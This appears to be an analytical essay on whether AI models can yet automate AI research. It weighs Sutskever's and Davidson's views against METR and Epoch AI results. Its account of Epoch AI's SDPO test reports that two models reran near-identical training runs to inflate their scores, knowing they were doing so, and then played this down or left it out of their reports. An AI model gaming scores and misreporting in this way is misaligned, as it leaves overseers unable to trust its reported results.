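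Sutskever argued for an age of research on the grounds that AlexNet and the transformer needed few chips. Researchers can find an idea with little compute, but if the idea's value grows with scale, they will underrate it or pass it over in a small experiment. Moravec's 1976 argument fits this pattern better than either "compute" or "ideas" alone, since he expected faster machines to help researchers see which methods were good.

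Davidson (2026) reasons in *Updates from METR report* that if much algorithmic progress depends on methods that appear only at new scales, it could slow sharply whenever training compute stopped growing. AI researchers working for free would not remove that obstacle. Davidson notes that METR did not foresee a bottleneck, and counts this as evidence against the worry.

### Can models supply the ideas?

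If compute could produce the missing ideas, the disagreement would matter much less. A company could accept everything Sutskever says about learning and still expect to find those ideas by running its existing models as researchers. Davidson thinks AI labour has already about doubled the speed of progress, going by METR's report of November 2026. That would be a large increase from the 15 to 20 percent speedup Amodei estimated in February.

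*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of short posts, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nobody attributed that to AI doing research. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just adopted large-scale RL a year later. If so, each company had one speed-up from a known method, and there is no sign yet of a self-reinforcing process. The trend lines alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

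In a direct test, Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method at least as good as a recent human one that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

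By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure was 15 percent. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

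The models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. Knowing the SDPO method helped them less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short, even though Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

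*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar result from a test based on two unpublished papers. Agents received each paper's main question, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but could not make substantial progress on the questions.

Some evidence on the other side comes from *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, which describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. Each attempt is quick and produces a clear score, so a model can try many things. RL methods for large models are slower and noisier to test, and both of Epoch AI's models misled their readers in pursuit of a good score.

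According to 张, O'Neill makes a different distinction, between research with a definite target and research whose target nobody can state in advance. His example of the second kind is Radford's decision to train a model to predict text when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. Epoch AI's test had a definite target, so it was the easier kind by O'Neill's standard, but the models still failed it.

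This supports Sutskever's view to the extent that new ideas still came from people in 2026. It is much weaker evidence on whether human-level AI needs a new principle of learning, because SDPO itself improves existing methods. A failure by two models also cannot show a lasting limit. Epoch AI judged that they did far better than models from a year earlier would have, and their developers had released successors by the time Epoch AI published the results.
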